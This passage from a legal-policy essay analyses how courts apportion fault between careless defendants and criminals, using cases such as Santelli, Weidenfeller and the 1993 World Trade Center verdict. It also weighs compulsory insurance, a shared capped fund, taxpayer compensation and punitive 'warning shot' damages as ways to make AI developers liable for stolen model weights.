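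In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, a man killed a motel guest, and the guest's estate sued the motel's owner. Judge Friedlander (2012), writing for Indiana's Court of Appeals, adopted section 14, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed the next year. Justice Rucker (2013) explained that the legislature had abolished joint and several liability in ordinary negligence cases and told juries to count intentional acts when they divide fault. The owner also had no right to recover the killer's share from the killer, so it would have been odd to make the owner pay it. The court left juries free to assign more fault to a careless owner than to a criminal.

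States differ widely on whether a careless defendant can reduce its share by pointing to a crime it should have prevented. Rucker lists Florida, Kansas and Tennessee among those that don't allow this. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota, like Indiana, hold each wrongdoer to its own share. The hospital's location could therefore affect how much the families collect, as well as whether they can establish duty and proximate cause. Florida's rule would help them keep any damages they won with the help of the anthrax precedent. In Alaska, they might win under the explosives precedent but collect only part of their damages.

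California takes a middle course, as *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (Wiener, 1991) illustrates. A gunman attacked Allen Weidenfeller in a bar's car park, and Weidenfeller sued the bar over its poor lighting and security. The jury put his economic loss at $122,500 and his noneconomic loss, such as pain, at $250,000. It assigned 75% of the fault to the gunman, 20% to the bar and 5% to Weidenfeller. The bar owed 95% of the economic loss but only 20% of the noneconomic loss, or $166,375 in total. With full joint liability it would have owed $353,875. The court thought it absurd to make a careless defendant pay more just because the other wrongdoer acted deliberately.

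Suppose the hospital patients' families lost $60 million, including $20 million in economic losses and $40 million in noneconomic losses. The amount the developer owed would depend on the liability rule and on its share of the fault.

| Rule | Developer 20% at fault | Developer 68% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 14 | $60 million | $60 million |
| New York | $28 million | $60 million |
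| California | $28 million | $47.2 million |
| Indiana | $12 million | $40.8 million |

New York's rule resembles California's unless the defendant's share of fault exceeds 50%, in which case the defendant is normally liable for all the damages. New York also lets a claimant exclude from the calculation the share of anyone the court cannot reach despite a diligent search, which could help when the criminals have disappeared.

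I don't expect section 14 to spread quickly, because many legislatures have cut back joint liability. It is still the better rule for stolen weights. The Californian objection is persuasive when a defendant's carelessness merely coincided with a crime, but less so when the missing precaution was meant to keep criminals from getting a weapon.

### The 1993 World Trade Center verdict

The 68% in the table comes from a real jury verdict. On February 26, 1993, terrorists set off a fertiliser bomb in a van in the public garage beneath the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring hundreds. Victims sued the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public body that owned the complex. In 2005 the jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault and the terrorists 32%.

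In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.*, New York's Appellate Division upheld a verdict that blamed the landlord, the Port Authority, more than the bombers. Presiding Justice Lippman (2008) based the decision on what the Port Authority had known. In 1985 a consultant had called a bombing attempt probable and the garage highly vulnerable. The Port Authority's own planning office had described how terrorists could park a car bomb there and leave, and had recommended closing the garage to the public. Managers refused, partly to keep the parking revenue, although only 400 of the 2,000 spaces were public.

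Lippman accepted that the bombers were morally worse than the Port Authority. But the jury also had to consider how much each side had contributed to the harm, and the Port Authority had made the attack very easy to carry out. He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a subway clerk had fallen asleep and failed to call for help during an assault. That was one junior employee's lapse, whereas the Port Authority's managers had repeatedly chosen to leave a known danger in place.

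A lawyer for the hospital patients' families would look for similar documents. If the developer's security team had warned that one employee could copy the weights, and managers had rejected a second-approval requirement to save time, a jury might well put most of the fault on the developer. That would be less likely if managers had adopted the requirement and a tired colleague had given the approval without looking. The developer could also point out that the bombers needed only a van and a fuse, while the criminals who attacked the hospital had to retrain a model and break into a network.

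The Port Authority also wanted to show that the terrorists would have carried out a similar bombing elsewhere. Lippman rejected this causation argument because an attack at another time and place would not have injured the same people in the same way. A developer would have a better argument if the attackers could have hit the same hospital with a free model.

In *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade...*, Sebok (2008) wrote that the Port Authority stood to pay up to $100 million to 55 victims or their families. New York's highest court reversed in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig.* (2011). Judge Jones held that the Port Authority was immune because deciding how to protect the complex was a discretionary government function. The appeal concerned an award of $824,100 to Antonio Ruiz, one of 648 people who had sued. It did not cover Linda Nash's separate judgment,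 which another court had already affirmed.

A private developer could not claim this immunity. Mausler points out in *New York State's Highest Court Reverses Major Tort Award* that the majority never ruled on how to divide fault. Lippman's reasoning on that point could still persuade another judge, although it carries less weight because a higher court reversed the decision.

### Compulsory insurance

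Even if a court divides fault in the victims' favour, they cannot recover more from a developer than it has. Insurance can add to the amount available, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy much of it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise bear. A legislature would therefore have to make insurance compulsory.

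To make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for a developer with $5 billion in assets, the law would have to require about $25 billion of insurance under negligence, or $32.5 billion under strict liability. The insurer would also have to charge developers less if they had better security, because if it charged them all the same, an insured company would save nothing by being careful. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because the company no longer fears losing even its own assets.

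Insurers can observe some precautions more easily than others. An inspector can check that a limit on outgoing data exists, but would find it harder to tell whether colleagues read each other's access requests before approving them. Outside testers could help by trying to steal the weights. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that insurance has another advantage, because a cautious insurer could refuse to cover a developer whose managers underrate the danger.

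But insurance does not replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do. If a developer owed the hospital's patients nothing, its liability insurer would owe them nothing either and would have no reason to ask how the developer stored its weights.

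Insurers are moving away from AI risks and preparing to exclude them from coverage (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard forms that exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability policies (Recamara 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement coverage from an "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

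These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what insurance a frontier developer could buy. They might affect the hospital more directly, because if patients sued it, its insurer could argue that injuries from an AI-assisted attack arose out of generative AI, even though the hospital was not using the model. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

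A cyber policy might cover the hospital's own losses, but it may also exclude state-backed attacks. Merck's insurers refused to pay for losses from the NotPetya attack, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, but many newer cyber policies exclude serious state-backed attacks more clearly.

Compulsory insurance could still work for a theft with no precedent, because developers would pay the premiums in advance. But without past thefts to study, an insurer would have to guess how likely one was, and would probably charge a lot or offer little coverage. Insurance is therefore better suited to losses the size of the hospital's than to a $200 billion catastrophe.

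A simpler rule would allow only companies with large assets to hold dangerous models. Shavell objects that this excludes companies that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. His example is a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 that could cause a few million dollars of damage in a rare accident. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) raises the same concern about insurance requirements. A $37.5 billion minimum for frontier models would exclude all but a few very large companies.

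### A shared fund with a cap

Nuclear power had a similar insurance problem, and Congress dealt with it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each large American reactor now carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they run. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. The scheme covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage, which makes it a closer model for stolen weights than it may seem.

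AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Six frontier developers would have to promise about $2.7 billion each to create a $16 billion fund, which would cover only 8% of a $200 billion loss. But victims could collect from the fund even if the developer that lost the weights went bankrupt. The contributions would also give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' security, and perhaps to share its own methods with them.

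The cap is the main weakness. A developer worth $100 billion whose liability was capped at $5 billion would face the same costs as the $5 billion developer in the table, so under strict liability it would choose the basic regime. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people and not to reduce risk. He thinks a cap may suit nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe.

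His objection is less convincing for stolen weights, because regulators know much more about keeping an employee away from a file than about controlling a model's behavior. A law could cap liability only for developers that pass a security inspection, and charge larger contributions to those with weaker protections. This arrangement could work for a single theft with no warning, because the companies would already have agreed to pay. The state would have to cover anything above the cap, as it sometimes does for nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI companies when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or energy.

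### Compensation from taxpayers

The government can also pay the victims itself. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. The original fund paid about $7 billion, and the average payment for a death was about $2 million. People who accepted the money generally gave up the right to sue the airlines, whose liability Congress had also limited to their insurance coverage. About 97% of the eligible families took part.

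A fund like this could pay everyone injured in the hospital attack without requiring proof of which model the criminals used, which is the evidence the families are least likely to have. It also needs no history of earlier thefts, since Congress can create it after the attack. But Congress acted because nearly 3,000 people had died on one day, and it might do nothing for a few families in one city.

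Limiting a developer's liability removes some of its incentive to guard its weights, and paying victims from a public fund does not replace that incentive. Congress could restore part of it by letting the government sue a careless developer for what the fund had paid. The government would then have to prove causation, which is difficult, but it has better intelligence and more money than the victims' families.

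### Charging for disasters in smaller cases

Weil's proposed extra damages for smaller accidents would be punitive. They would apply if an AI system did harm that its developer could afford to pay for, but the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe. He calls such incidents near misses or warning shots.

The size of the punitive award in each smaller case depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose a developer could pay only $5 billion of a $200 billion catastrophe, leaving $195 billion uncollectable. If there were 1,000 smaller cases for every catastrophe, courts could add $195 million to the damages in each. If there were only ten, they would have to add $19.5 billion to each, nearly four times what the developer could pay. If there were none, the method could not work. Weil concedes that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme disasters when warning shots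 are rare.

Weil worries that developers might learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger one. Theft cases would usually meet this condition easily, because a precaution such as requiring a second approval protects the weights whether the thief wants to extort money from a hospital or make a biological weapon. The hospital attack is also a plausible warning shot, since someone else could do much worse with the same copy.

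The first use of a stolen model could be the catastrophe itself. A foreign state that takes the weights for a single operation would have strong reason to keep the theft secret until then. Even if the developer discovers the theft before anyone is hurt, liability may not help, because nobody has an injury to sue over.

The law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change, but the Constitution would limit even a statute. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Adding $195 million in punitive damages to the families'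 $60 million in compensation would give a ratio of about three to one, while adding $19.5 billion would give a ratio of 325 to one.

If warning shots are rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval for AI systems, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. For stolen weights, the equivalent would be a regulator inspecting a developer's security before the developer trains or keeps a dangerous model. Shavell notes that safety regulation works even on companies with few assets, provided the regulator knows what to require. But a developer that followed the rules would still have no financial reason to consider the remaining risk.
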